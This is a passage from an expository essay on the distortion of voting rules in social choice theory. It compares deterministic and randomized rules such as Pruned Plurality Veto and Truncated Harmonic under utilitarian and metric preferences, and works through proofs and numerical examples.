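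The constants matter most when there are few alternatives. The proven bound for the Stable Lottery rule is better than the one for the Harmonic rule only when there are at least 31 alternatives. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) calculates exact worst cases for up to five alternatives. It first proves that in the worst case each voter always values their top few alternatives equally and the rest at zero, which leaves few enough cases for a computer to search.

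With five alternatives, they found that no lottery can guarantee a distortion below 2.303. Drawing in proportion to harmonic points achieves 2.682. Mixing in a uniform draw about 30% of the time raises this to 3.173, even though the mixture's distortion grows more slowly with the number of alternatives. Among deterministic rules that award fixed points for each position, the best they found has a distortion of 11.418. For a short list of options, then, the uniform draw does more harm than good, but lotteries already have a large advantage over single winners.

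### The dispute over normalization

All these figures depend on giving each voter one point, which brings back the objection that nobody can compare one person's utility with another's. The convention also makes a voter's influence depend on which alternatives are on the ballot. Suppose 51 voters want only a and 49 want only b, so a has the higher welfare, 51 to 49. If we add a near-copy of a that its supporters like just as much, they split their points between the two. The welfare of a falls to 25.5, and b now has the highest welfare, although nobody has changed their mind about a or b.

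Some of the defences of normalization that Aziz collects carry little weight here. Normalization prevents people from inflating their numbers, but this is irrelevant when voters submit only rankings. Aziz also suggests reading a utility as the voter's certainty of liking an alternative. A sum of 1 would then be natural if exactly one alternative suited each voter, but that is rarely the case. The equal-say argument supports treating voters equally in some way, but not specifically by making their utilities sum to 1.

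Economists have given axiomatic arguments for a different form, relative utilitarianism, which scales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) lists three such arguments, by Karni, by Dhillon and Mertens, and by Segal. Dhillon and Mertens do not assume that utilities are comparable between people, but they do assume that the alternatives include each person's best and worst possible outcomes, which an ordinary ballot may not include.

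Under this unit-range convention, the 51 voters in the example still give a full point to a, and adding the copy changes nothing. But each first place is now worth 1, where before it could be worth as little as 1/m, so a plurality winner has welfare of at least n/m and the distortion is at most m. The profile with the common second choice shows that no deterministic rule can get below m − 1. For 100 alternatives, the best distortion a deterministic rule can guarantee falls from about 5,000 to about 100, only because indifferent voters count for more.

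The Harmonic rule does worse here because a voter may now value fifty alternatives at 1 each, so an alternative's points no longer limit its welfare. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues prove that its distortion rises to order m^(2/3)·(log m)^(1/3). For 100 alternatives, their upper bound rises from about 23 to about 75. The Stable Lottery rule keeps its bound of 2√m, because the proof requires only that no voter values anything above 1 and that each voter's utilities add up to at least 1, which is true under both conventions. For someone unsure how to equalize voters, this is a stronger reason to prefer the Stable Lottery rule than the slightly slower growth of its distortion under unit-sum utilities.

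Another option is to measure welfare by the geometric mean of the voters' utilities, called Nash welfare, instead of their sum. Multiplying one voter's utilities by a constant does not change which lottery has the higher Nash welfare, so no normalization is needed. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues prove that some lottery always comes within a factor of 2(1 + ln 2m) of the best Nash welfare, about 12.6 for 100 alternatives. However, Nash welfare gives great weight to whoever is worst off, and it is zero if even one voter gets nothing from the outcome. It is therefore of little use for judging a single winner and better suited to lotteries or to dividing a budget.

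## A deterministic rule with guarantees in both cases

Among deterministic rules, Plurality has close to the best possible utilitarian guarantee, and Plurality Veto has the best possible metric guarantee. If we knew whether preferences had a metric structure, we could choose the right rule, but a wrong guess can lead to a very bad outcome.

### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose five alternatives have 200 first places each, and plurality elects a. Put a at one end of a line of length 1, its 200 supporters at the midpoint, and all other voters and alternatives at the far end. These distances fit the ballots if the other 800 voters rank a last. The total distance is 200 × 0.5 + 800 × 1 = 900 to a and 100 to any other alternative, a ratio of 9. With m alternatives, the same arrangement gives a ratio of 2m − 1, or 199 for 100 alternatives. The ratio can't be higher, because at least 1/m of the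 voters rank the winner first and so prefer it to every rival, and the majority bound with w = 1/m is also 2m − 1.

Plurality Veto fails on the thousand ballots from the first section, where A, B, C and D are each first on 249 ballots, X is first on four, and nearly everybody else puts X second. An alternative can win Plurality Veto only if it is first on at least as many ballots as it is last. This follows from the pairing of voters in the proof of the bound of 3, where each voter likes the winner at least as much as their partner's favourite. If a voter ranks the winner last, their partner's favourite must therefore be the winner. No two voters share a partner, so each ballot that ranks the winner last is matched with a different ballot that ranks it first.

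A, B, C and D each have 249 first places and 250 last places. X is never last, so X wins whatever order the voters act in. If the 996 voters who rank X second care only about their favourites, electing X loses a factor of 312 in total utility.

Gkatzelis and colleagues use this construction to show that the utilitarian distortion of Plurality Veto is at least of order n/m. The exact loss is nm/(m − 1)² − 1/(m − 1), which is about 312,500 for a million voters and five alternatives. So the rule's distortion cannot be bounded in terms of the number of alternatives alone. The Copeland rule does even worse, because it always elects a Condorcet winner, even one that might have no value to any voter.

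### Removing alternatives with few first places

Plurality's utilitarian guarantee rests on a single fact, which is that the winner has at least n/m first places. An alternative with a fixed fraction of that number would do almost as well. Gkatzelis and colleagues therefore remove the alternatives that fall short and let Plurality Veto choose among the others. Their rule, Pruned Plurality Veto, has a parameter ε > 0 and works as follows:

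1. Remove every alternative with fewer than εn/((6 + ε)m) first places.
2. Delete the removed alternatives from all ballots, leaving the order of the others unchanged.
3. Run Plurality Veto on the shortened ballots.

Some alternative always survives, because at least one has n/m or more first places and the threshold is below n/m. Voters whose favourite is eliminated give their point to the surviving alternative they like best.

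The utilitarian guarantee follows as it does for plurality. The winner has at least εn/((6 + ε)m) first places, each worth at least 1/m, and the maximum welfare is n, so the utilitarian distortion is at most

$$\frac{(6+\varepsilon)\,m^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The metric guarantee is harder to prove, because pruning may remove the best alternative. A lemma limits how much this can weaken the guarantee. Let τn be the threshold, o the best alternative, y the survivor closest to o, and D the distance between o and y.

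There are fewer than m removed alternatives, each with fewer than τn first places. So at least (1 − τm)n voters still have their true favourite on the ballot. That favourite is at least D away from o, because y is the closest survivor. A voter who prefers it to o must be at least D/2 from o, by the triangle inequality. Adding up these voters gives

$$SC(o) \ge (1-\tau m)\,\frac{nD}{2}.$$

Electing y instead of o adds at most D to each voter's distance, so SC(y) ≤ SC(o) + nD. Putting the two together,

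$$SC(y) \le \left(1+\frac{2}{1-\tau m}\right) SC(o).$$

The rule's threshold gives τm = ε/(6 + ε), so the factor becomes 3 + ε/3. The Plurality Veto winner's total distance from the voters is at most three times that of the best survivor. Multiplying the two factors gives Gkatzelis and colleagues' bound of 9 + ε on metric distortion.

Because the lemma doesn't depend on Plurality Veto, any rule with a constant metric distortion could choose among the survivors instead, and its constant would grow by a factor of 3 + ε/3. With Copeland, for example, the bound is 15 + 5ε/3.

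On the thousand ballots with ε = 1, the threshold is 1,000/35, or about 28.6 first places. X has four, so step 1 removes it. The winner among A, B, C and D then depends on the lower places on the ballots and the order in which voters act. Whichever wins is optimal in the utility story from the first section, and in the distance story its total distance is about 2.5 times the optimum.

Other utilities that fit the ballots give a larger loss. Suppose A wins, its supporters and the four voters who rank X first are indifferent between all five alternatives, and everyone else splits their point between their top two. X then has a welfare of 424 and A has 51, so welfare is lower by a factor of 8.4.

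### A better metric bound for the same rule

Gkatzelis and colleagues call a metric distortion of 9 undesirably high, and leave open whether it can be lowered. Their proof multiplies two losses, one from replacing the best alternative with the best survivor and one from Plurality Veto's choice among the survivors. Each loss can come close to a factor of 3. In the distance story, adding arms to the star would raise the 2.5 towards 3. But the two losses cannot both be that large, and applying the pairing of voters directly to the pruned ballots shows why.

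Let x be the winner and let j = π(i) be the partner of voter i. Write f(j) for j's favourite among the survivors. Voter i likes x at least as much as f(j), so

$$d(i,x) \le d(i,o) + d(o,j) + d(j,f(j)).$$

If j's true favourite survived, the last term is at most d(j,o), exactly as in the original proof. If pruning removed it, then f(j) is still no farther from j than y is, so the last term is at most d(j,o) + D. Only voters who lost their favourite add the extra D, and there are fewer than τmn of them. Summing over all voters,

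$$SC(x) \le 3\,SC(o) + \tau m\,nD \le \left(3 + \frac{2\tau m}{1-\tau m}\right)SC(o) = \left(3+\frac{\varepsilon}{3}\right)SC(o).$$

The second inequality uses the lower bound on SC(o) from the lemma. So the rule's metric distortion is at most 3 + ε/3, which approaches 3 as ε shrinks.

This argument is not in the 2023 paper and has not been peer reviewed, so the few lines above are its only support. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published improvement on 9 + ε. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, still cite the 2023 rule as having the optimal order of growth in both cases.

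The direct argument also works for the version of Plurality Veto in which all voters strike simultaneously, because that version's winners satisfy the same pairing condition. That version can elect an alternative that all voters rank below some other one, a flaw that Rossi repairs. Pruning also fixes this flaw, because every surviving alternative is some voter's favourite.

Pruning does violate another property that Rossi wants to keep, which is that no loser should lie in the space between tied winners. For example, if A, B, C and D are at the corners of a tetrahedron with X at its centre, and those four tie for the win, X loses even though it lies between them.

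### What ε trades

A larger ε removes more alternatives, which improves the utilitarian guarantee and weakens the metric one. The table gives the figures for five alternatives and 1,000 voters.

| ε | First places needed to survive | Metric distortion at most, by the 2023 proof | Metric distortion at most, by the direct argument | Utilitarian distortion at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 9.1 | 3.03 | 1,525 |
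| 1 | 28.6 | 10 | 3.33 | 175 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 12 | 4 | 75 |
| 6 | 100 | 15 | 5 | 50 |

With ε = 0.1, X's four first places are enough to keep it in. It wins as before, and the loss could again be 312. Any ε above about 0.12 eliminates X.

For five alternatives, plurality has a metric distortion of 9 and a utilitarian distortion of 13.5. The direct argument shows that Pruned Plurality Veto has a metric distortion of at most 3.33, but its utilitarian guarantee is still 13 times weaker than plurality's. If the only metric bound for the new rule were 9 + ε, plurality would have better guarantees in both cases, and there would be no reason to use the new rule on so short a list.

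A guarantee of 175 is also very weak in absolute terms. A uniform random draw from the five alternatives guarantees a factor of 5. With 100 alternatives, the rule's guarantee is 70,000. Every deterministic rule can lose a factor of at least 4,901 in that case, so most of the weakness comes from choosing a single winner deterministically, but pruning adds to it.

The rule's actual welfare loss can also be large, not just the bound on it. Suppose that in the thousand-voter example, 32 voters instead rank X first and 242 each rank A, B, C and D first. X is now above the threshold of 28.6. If the 32 spread their last places evenly, each of the others is last 250 times and first 242 times, so X must win. If X's supporters are indifferent and everyone else cares only about their favourite, X has a welfare of 6.4 and the others have 248.4 each, a loss of a factor of 39. Pruning limits the size of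 such losses but doesn't prevent them.

With few voters, pruning has no effect. When n is at most (6 + ε)m/ε, the threshold is at most one first place, so the rule removes only alternatives that nobody ranks first, which Plurality Veto could never elect anyway. For ε = 1, the two rules are therefore identical up to 35 voters with five alternatives, and up to 700 voters with 100 alternatives. Plurality Veto's worst case is also less severe in small groups. Its winner always has at least one first place, so plurality's bound of nm applies to it too. For 20 voters and five alternatives, this bound is 100.

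### Why a metric distortion of exactly 3 is out of reach

However small ε is, the metric bound stays slightly above 3. Gkatzelis and colleagues prove that some excess is unavoidable. Any deterministic rule whose utilitarian distortion is of smaller order than m²√m has a metric distortion strictly greater than 3. Their proof uses a profile on which every possible winner is bad in one way or another. A version with 100 alternatives and 660 voters looks like this:

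- 66 large alternatives have nine first places each.
- 33 small alternatives have two first places each.
- X has no first places but is second on every ballot.
- After their top two, all voters rank the small alternatives above the large ones.

If the rule elects X, the voters may care only about their favourites, and the utilitarian loss is infinite.

If the rule elects a small alternative, its two supporters may be indifferent between all 100 alternatives, while the other 658 voters each split their one point equally between their top two. The winner then has a welfare of 0.02 and X has 329.02, so the loss is a factor of 16,451.

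That leaves the large alternatives, whose total distance from the voters can be much greater than X's. Suppose X, the small alternatives and their 66 supporters are at the centre of a star. Each large alternative is at the end of its own arm of length 2, with its nine supporters halfway along. The total distance to X is 594, because the 594 supporters of large alternatives are each 1 unit from the centre. The total distance to any large alternative is 9 × 1 + 585 × 3 + 66 × 2 = 1,896, which is 3.19 times the total for X.

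The supporters of the small alternatives cause the excess over 3. They are at distance 0 from X and 2 from the winner, so they raise the winner's cost but not X's.

For larger m, the construction keeps one third of the alternatives small and gives them a combined share of 1/√m of the voters. The utilitarian distortion from electing a small alternative then grows like m²√m/6. A rule whose utilitarian distortion is of smaller order must therefore elect a large alternative once m is large enough, which gives it a metric distortion of 3 + (2√m − 1)/(m − 1).

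The published proof has a gap, which replacing its distances with the star closes. The proof splits the large alternatives into two groups and treats the groups as interchangeable. Its distances require supporters of small alternatives to rank the winner's group below the other group, whichever group contains the winner. A fixed set of ballots cannot meet this requirement for both groups. On the star, all the large alternatives are equally far from those voters, so the voters can rank them in any order and the theorem still holds.

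The excess in this theorem shrinks towards zero as m grows, so in 2023 the best constant was known only to lie somewhere from just above 3 to 9. Given the direct argument, the remaining question is how much utilitarian distortion a rule must have if its metric distortion is close to 3. The same profile gives an answer when the small alternatives have a fixed share φ of the voters. Electing a small alternative can give a utilitarian distortion of about m²/(6φ), and electing a large one gives a metric distortion above 3 + 2φ once m is large enough.

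With φ = 1/10 and many alternatives, any deterministic rule with metric distortion at most 3.2 must have utilitarian distortion of at least about 1.7m². Pruned Plurality Veto with ε = 0.6 guarantees metric distortion of at most 3.2 and utilitarian distortion of at most 11m². Another deterministic rule with the same metric guarantee could therefore improve the utilitarian guarantee by at most a constant factor of about seven.

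### Ballots with some randomness

All these guarantees assume that each ballot gives the exact order of a voter's utilities or distances. Alipour and Goyal drop this assumption in the utilitarian case. They find it odd that the worst-case measure ranks plurality above Copeland and Borda, although plurality ignores everything below first place and lets similar alternatives split their vote. They instead use the Plackett–Luce model, in which voters rank from the top down, drawing one alternative at a time with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$ for an alternative of utility u. A larger β makes the rankings less random. Utilities lie between 0 and 1 and need not sum to 1, and the number of voters tends to infinity.

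The model rules out the first story about the thousand ballots. A voter who cares only about A has no reason to rank X above B, C or D, so X would come second on about a quarter of such ballots instead of all of them. In a direct vote, A would then beat X by roughly 625 to 375. More generally, a high position on many ballots now shows that voters value an alternative. Alipour and Goyal prove that the utilitarian distortion of both Copeland and Borda is at most

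$$\beta\,\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is barely more than β when β is large and does not depend on the number of alternatives.

For Pruned Plurality Veto, they prove a lower bound of β ln m/6 over a wide range of β. In their example, the best alternative is worth 1/2 to half of the voters and nothing to the others, who value every rival slightly more. Voters seldom rank it first, because those who value it at 1/2 value other alternatives at 1. It is ranked last more often than first, so it cannot win Plurality Veto, by the same test used earlier to show that X must win. Pruning makes no difference when ε is 1.3 or less, because the random draws then give every alternative enough first places to survive.

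The lower bound grows so slowly that it exceeds the upper bound for Copeland and Borda only when ln m is greater than 6, or above about 400 alternatives. With fewer alternatives, these results do not prove that Pruned Plurality Veto is worse than Copeland or Borda. They do show that Copeland and Borda, which have no finite utilitarian guarantee when ballots are exact, have a good one if voters rank alternatives they value equally in random order. Noise can also weaken metric guarantees. Alipour and Goyal cite a result by Goyal and Sarmasakar that noise can make the metric distortion of Plurality Veto grow with the number of alternatives, so the bound of 3 also depends on voters ranking the alternatives without error.

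## A randomized rule with guarantees in both cases, and the cost of incomplete rankings

With 100 alternatives, every deterministic rule can lose a factor of at least 4,901 in total utility, while the Stable Lottery rule loses at most a factor of 20. This is a good reason to randomize a rule meant for both cases. But the lotteries with the best utilitarian guarantees have no metric guarantee, and random dictatorship, which has a good metric guarantee, can lose a great deal of utility.

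### How the older lotteries fail

Half the time, the Harmonic and Stable Lottery rules draw uniformly from all m alternatives, including any that every voter ranks last. Suppose all the voters and four of five alternatives lie within 1 unit of each other, and the fifth alternative is a million units away. Each voter's expected distance from the winner is then at least 100,000, although choosing any of the other four would keep it to at most 1. The fifth alternative could be arbitrarily far away, so Gkatzelis and colleagues conclude that both rules have unbounded metric distortion.

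Drawing a winner by harmonic points alone doesn't help, because an alternative still earns 1/m of a point from each voter who ranks it last. Excluding alternatives that everybody ranks below some other one isn't enough either. Suppose 999 voters stand at a, and one voter stands midway between a and z and ranks z first. A lottery that gives z a 10% chance has an expected total distance about 200 times that of a. To avoid this, z's chance of winning has to shrink with the share of voters who prefer it.

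Random dictatorship does this, giving z a chance of one in a thousand, and its metric distortion is below 3. But *Explainable and Efficient Randomized Voting Rules* (Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2023) shows that its utilitarian distortion is of order m^1.5. A short argument gives the upper bound. Let plu(a) be the plurality score of a. Then a wins with probability plu(a)/n and has welfare of at least plu(a)/m, so the expected welfare is at least the sum of plu(a)²/(nm) over all alternatives, which is at least n/m².

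For a second lower bound, let o be the best alternative and s(a) the total utility that a's supporters would get from o. They value a at least as much, so both the welfare and the plurality score of a are at least s(a). The expected welfare is then at least the sum of s(a)²/n, which is never less than SW(o)²/(nm). A number that exceeds two others also exceeds their geometric mean, so

$$\mathbb{E}[SW] \ge \sqrt{\frac{n}{m^2}\cdot\frac{SW(o)^2}{nm}} = \frac{SW(o)}{m^{1.5}}.$$

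The following profile, with 100 alternatives and 1,650 voters, shows how the loss comes about:

- 33 popular alternatives have 40 first places each.
- 33 niche alternatives have ten first places each.
- 34 alternatives, including X, have none.

Suppose each supporter of a niche alternative splits their point equally between that alternative and X, and each supporter of a popular alternative gives 1/35 of their point to it and to each of the 34 alternatives that nobody ranks first. X then has a welfare of 203, a niche alternative has 5 and a popular one has about 1.1. Random dictatorship never elects X, and its expected welfare is 1.9, which is lower by a factor of 106. A uniform draw that ignores the ballots would lose at most a factor of 100.

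Noise in the ballots somewhat reduces the worst-case distortion. In the Plackett–Luce model from the previous section, Alipour and Goyal show that the utilitarian distortion of random dictatorship is at most m·e^β, but can still come close to m when β is large.

### The Truncated Harmonic rule

Gkatzelis and colleagues' randomized rule, which has a parameter ε > 0, starts from the Plurality Veto winner and gives other alternatives a small chance of being chosen.

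1. Find the Plurality Veto winner, w.
2. Draw one voter i uniformly at random.
3. Elect each alternative Y that i prefers to w with probability $\varepsilon/(6H_m r_i(Y))$, where $r_i(Y)$ is Y's place on i's ballot and $H_m = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m$. With the remaining probability, elect w.

Whichever voter is drawn, the alternatives that voter ranks above w have a total probability of less than ε/6. With ε = 1, the rule therefore elects w, the Plurality Veto winner, with probability at least 5/6. An alternative that every voter ranks below w cannot be elected, and one that few voters prefer to w has only a small chance of being elected.

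The metric proof compares the extra distance the rule risks with the distance voters already have to w. A voter who prefers Y to w is at least d(w,Y)/2 from w, by the triangle inequality. A voter who prefers several alternatives to w is at least half of any weighted average of their distances from w, as long as the weights add up to no more than 1. With weights $1/(H_m r_i(Y))$, adding up the voters gives

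$$SC(w) \ge \frac12 \sum_i \sum_{Y \succ_i w} \frac{d(w,Y)}{H_m r_i(Y)}.$$

Electing Y instead of w adds at most n·d(w,Y) to the total distance. Multiplying this bound by Y's chance of winning and summing over all Y gives ε/6 times the double sum above, which is at most (ε/3)·SC(w). The expected total distance is therefore at most (1 + ε/3)·SC(w). Plurality Veto guarantees that SC(w) is at most three times the optimum, so the metric distortion is at most 3 + ε.

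To prove the utilitarian guarantee, Gkatzelis and colleagues again derive two lower bounds on the expected welfare. The version here rearranges their steps slightly to give a simple constant, assuming that ε is at most 2.

First, let a be the utility that o gets from voters who prefer it to w. All other voters value w at least as much as o, so SW(w) ≥ SW(o) − a. A voter's r-th choice is worth at most 1/r to them, so o wins with probability at least εa/(6nH_m). Therefore

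$$\mathbb{E}[SW] \ge \left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{6}\right)(SW(o)-a) + \frac{\varepsilon\, a\, SW(o)}{6nH_m} \ge \frac{\varepsilon\, SW(o)^2}{6nH_m}.$$

Second, let S be the total utility that voters place on alternatives they prefer to w. They spread the remaining n − S utility over w and alternatives they like no better than w, so SW(w) is at least (n − S)/m. The alternatives above w contribute at least εS²/(6nmH_m), by the same reasoning as before. In the worst case, S = n, voters place no value on w, and the expected welfare is still at least εn/(6mH_m).

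The geometric mean of the two bounds is ε·SW(o)/(6√m·H_m), so the utilitarian distortion is at most 6√m·H_m/ε. For a fixed ε, this is of order √m·log m, slightly worse than the Harmonic rule's √(m log m). It is worse because the Truncated Harmonic rule cannot use the Harmonic rule's uniform draw, which guarantees an expected welfare of n/(2m), and its own guaranteed minimum is smaller by a factor of order H_m.

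With ε = 1, the more elaborate rule's bound is 31 for five alternatives and 311 for 100. Random dictatorship's bound, m^1.5, is about 11 for five and 1,000 for 100. Random dictatorship has the better proven guarantee in both cases for up to 22 alternatives, so the more elaborate rule is worth considering only for longer lists. These are upper bounds, though, and the rules may rank differently on their exact worst cases.

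### Other starting points

The utilitarian proof doesn't depend on how w was chosen, and the metric proof uses only its total distance, so any lottery can be used to choose w. The resulting rule's metric distortion is 1 + ε/3 times the lottery's, and the utilitarian bound stays the same. The lottery of Cai, Frank and colleagues, which came after the 2023 paper, has a metric distortion of 2.1248. Using it would lower the rule's metric distortion to about 2.83 for ε = 1, which is lower than any deterministic rule can guarantee.

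Starting with random dictatorship gives a much simpler rule. It draws one voter and provisionally elects their favourite, then draws a second voter, who may replace that alternative with one they prefer, using the probabilities in step 3. This keeps the metric distortion below 3 + ε without running Plurality Veto. Neither variant has been peer reviewed, but both follow directly from the inequalities above.

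### The thousand ballots again

In the profile from the first section, A, B, C and D have 249 first places each and X has four, and X is second on the other 996 ballots. Plurality Veto elects X. With five alternatives, $H_5$ is 137/60, so 6·$H_5$ is 13.7. If the Truncated Harmonic rule with ε = 1 draws one of the 996 voters who rank X second, that voter's favourite wins with probability 1/13.7, or 0.073, and X wins otherwise. If it draws one of the other four, X wins. Overall, X wins with probability 0.927, and each of the others with probability 0.018.

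In the utility story, X has a welfare of 0.8 and every other alternative has 249.8. The rule's expected welfare is 18.9, so the optimum is 13.2 times as high. In the distance story, the total distance is 996 to X and 2,498 to any other alternative. The rule's expected total distance is 1,105, or 1.11 times the optimum.

| Rule | Chance that X wins | Loss in the utility story | Loss in the distance story |
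|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality Veto | 100% | 312 | 1 |
| Truncated Harmonic, ε = 1 | 92.7% | 13.2 | 1.11 |
| Harmonic | 21.0% | 1.26 | 2.19 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.4% | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Pruned Plurality Veto, ε = 1 | 0% | 1 | 2.51 |

Electing A, B, C or D instead of X 7% of the time cuts the loss in the utility case from 312 to 13, because each of them is worth much more than X. In the distance case, it increases the total distance by only 11%.

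One profile is not enough to rank the rules. The Harmonic rule looks like a reasonable compromise in the table, but its metric distortion is unbounded. In the variant from the previous section where 32 voters rank X first, Pruned Plurality Veto elects X and can lose a factor of 39. With the same utilities, the Truncated Harmonic rule loses a factor of 10.6.

### Deterministic rules when ballots list only a few names

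Both two-case rules need complete rankings, which voters rarely provide. New York City's ballots have room for five candidates and San Francisco's for ten (Sun and Zhu 2026, *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting*). If each voter ranks only their t favourite alternatives, the ballots are consistent with more possible intensities, so the worst case is at least as bad as with complete rankings.

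For deterministic rules, incomplete rankings don't weaken the utilitarian guarantee much, since plurality needs only one name per ballot and already has a distortion of order m². They weaken the metric guarantee considerably more. In *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (2019), Kempe proved that when each voter ranks only their top t of the m candidates, no deterministic rule can have a metric distortion below (2m − t)/t.

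A profile in which every alternative appears on the same share of ballots, t/m, shows why. Whichever alternative wins, its rivals could all be at a single point 1 unit away, with the voters who list the winner halfway between the two points and all other voters at the rivals' point. The winner's total distance from the voters is then 2m/t − 1 times that of any rival.

When each ballot ranks only its top t of m alternatives, the best general upper bound on distortion is 6m/t + 1, from *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (2021) by Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos. For two names per ballot, Sun and Zhu have found the exact value, which is 3 for three alternatives, 3.83 for four, 4.12 for five and m − 1 for six or more. Plurality, which uses one name per ballot, has distortion 2m − 1, so adding a second name roughly halves it.

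A rule that must also limit the loss of utility does much worse. Gkatzelis and colleagues prove this with a profile in which equal numbers of voters rank each of m − t + 1 alternatives first, and every ballot ranks the other t − 1 alternatives second to t-th in the same order. If the rule elects one of those t − 1, the loss is infinite if voters care only about their favourites.

The rule must therefore elect an alternative w that some voters rank first and no one else lists. The other voters might all be at the same point as the other alternatives, 1 unit from w, with w's supporters halfway between that point and w. The total distance to w is then 2(m − t) + 1 times the total distance to any rival. Complete rankings could rule this out, for example by showing that most voters rank w third.

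The table shows what this means for 100 alternatives. The last column applies to any deterministic rule with a finite utilitarian distortion, however large.

| Names per ballot | Best metric distortion, at least | Best metric distortion, at most | With any finite utilitarian distortion, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 199 | 199 |
| 2 | 99 | 99 | 197 |
| 10 | 19 | 61 | 181 |
| 50 | 3 | 13 | 101 |
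| 90 | 3 | 7.7 | 21 |

When preferences are metric, having voters list half the alternatives is nearly as good as having them rank all of them. But a rule designed for both metric and non-metric preferences still has a metric distortion of at least 101, which falls only when voters list almost all the alternatives.

Gkatzelis and colleagues also give a rule whose metric distortion grows no faster than m − t + 1 and whose utilitarian distortion stays of order m². If voters list at most half the alternatives, the rule is plurality. Otherwise, it removes every alternative with fewer than n/(2m) first places. If fewer than 2(m − t + 1) alternatives remain, it elects the one with the most first places. The remaining alternatives together hold at least half the first places, so when there are this few, one of them must have a large share.

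If more alternatives remain, each ballot still ranks at least half of them. The rule can then run Anagnostides and colleagues' method on the shortened ballots, which gives constant metric distortion. Both guarantees follow as they do for Pruned Plurality Veto.

### Lotteries when ballots list only a few names

Lotteries need much less information in the metric case. In *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020), Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah describe a randomized rule that uses only plurality scores and has a metric distortion of 3 − 2/m for m alternatives, and they prove that no rule with the same information does better. Longer lists help little at first. With 100 alternatives, the best possible metric distortion is 2.98 when each ballot lists one name and still at least 2.8 when it lists ten, by a lower bound reported by Kempe and also by Sun and Zhu.

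Allan Borodin and colleagues showed in 2022 that the best distortion in the utilitarian case grows as m/t or √m, whichever is larger. About √m names per ballot are therefore enough to match the growth rate for complete rankings.

No lottery can achieve both of these when lists are short. Gkatzelis and colleagues prove that a rule with metric distortion d has a utilitarian distortion of at least order (m/t)^1.5/d. For a constant d, this is worse than the best possible utilitarian distortion unless t is at least order m^(2/3), which is about 22 names for 100 alternatives, ignoring constants.

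The proof uses popular, niche and unlisted alternatives, much like the example against random dictatorship. Most voters list popular alternatives. A small share list niche ones, which come in separate blocks of t alternatives with few supporters each, and nobody lists X.

A rule with finite metric distortion can't give X any chance of winning, because all voters might rank X last and be extremely far from it. The rule can give each niche block only a very small chance, because everyone except the block's few supporters might be far from it. Yet X could be in place t + 1 on every niche voter's full ranking, just below the alternatives they list, and worth as much to them as any of those. The rule then mostly elects popular alternatives, each of which may be worth very little even to the voters who list it.

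For short lists, Gkatzelis and colleagues adapt the Truncated Harmonic rule by starting from the winner of Anagnostides and colleagues' method instead of Plurality Veto. The adapted rule has a metric distortion of order m/t and a utilitarian distortion of order m^1.5·H_t/t. Using the constants in the proof, with 100 alternatives, its utilitarian guarantee is better than random dictatorship's only when ballots list at least 21 names, and random dictatorship has a far better metric guarantee. Gkatzelis and colleagues also show that choosing randomly between two rules averages their metric guarantees and takes a weighted harmonic mean of their utilitarian ones, which gives a range of intermediate options.

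A better option is to start from a random voter's favourite, as in the two-voter rule above. If the second voter doesn't list that alternative, we know they prefer everything on their list to it. The metric distortion stays below 3 + ε, by the same proof as for complete rankings. The utilitarian distortion is of order m^1.5·H_t/(εt), because the published utilitarian proof for short lists also works for any starting alternative, with the additional observation that a voter who lists neither the starting alternative nor the best one values each of the t alternatives on their list at least as much as the best one.

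This variant improves on the 2023 rule's metric guarantee without worsening the order of the utilitarian one. Like the other variants, it has not been peer reviewed. It is still worse than the lower bound by a factor of about √t·H_t. Gkatzelis and colleagues leave open whether any rule with constant metric distortion can match the lower bound.

Besides collecting longer lists, one can ask voters about numerical values. Shah notes that a few such questions per voter can sharply reduce utilitarian distortion. Gkatzelis and colleagues suggest looking for questions that would improve the guarantees in both cases while requiring less from voters than a ranked list does.

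### Should a single decision depend on a draw?

The guarantees for lotteries are about averages, but a group that holds one election gets one winner. If the utility story about the thousand ballots is true, the Truncated Harmonic rule's average loss is a factor of 13.2. But in 93% of draws X wins and the loss is a factor of 312, the same as with Plurality Veto. Even over ten such elections, X would have a 47% chance of winning them all.

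A lottery also has no advantage when the probability distribution of voters' utilities is known. A lemma in *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) states that some deterministic rule then does at least as well on average as any given lottery. The lottery's expected result is an average over its possible winners, so it can't be better than choosing the best of them.

For example, in the evenly split vote between a and b from the section on metric preferences, a coin toss has an expected total distance of 50. Choosing a gives a total distance of either 25 or 75, which also averages 50 if both are equally likely. The coin toss's only advantage is that its expected distance is 50 in either case. This matters when nobody can justify a probability for either case, and when the same group might otherwise lose every time.

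The spread of outcomes matters as well as the average. *Random Dictators with a Random Referee* (2018) measures it by squared distortion, the ratio of the expected squared cost to the squared optimal cost. In the earlier example with 99 voters at a and one midway between a and b, random dictatorship has a distortion of only 2.98. But one draw in 100 elects b, whose cost is 199 times the optimum, so the squared distortion is 397, and it grows with the number of voters.

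In the paper's Random Referee rule, two randomly chosen voters each name their favourite and a third chooses between them. It elects b about three times in 10,000 draws, which brings the squared distortion down to 12.8. The Truncated Harmonic rule, like random dictatorship, can elect an alternative that only one voter in a thousand prefers to the usual winner. This is very unlikely, but it means that no limit on either rule's squared distortion holds for every number of voters. Maximal lotteries have such a limit, the 8.12 from the section on metric preferences.

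Voters also have to accept the procedure. Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues warn that rules with intricate randomization can be too complex to explain to the people affected. Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that ancient Athens chose representatives by lot, and that Rome elected two consuls a year who alternated leadership each month. When a group can divide the outcome as Rome did, the probabilities become shares of time or money, and people actually get the average.

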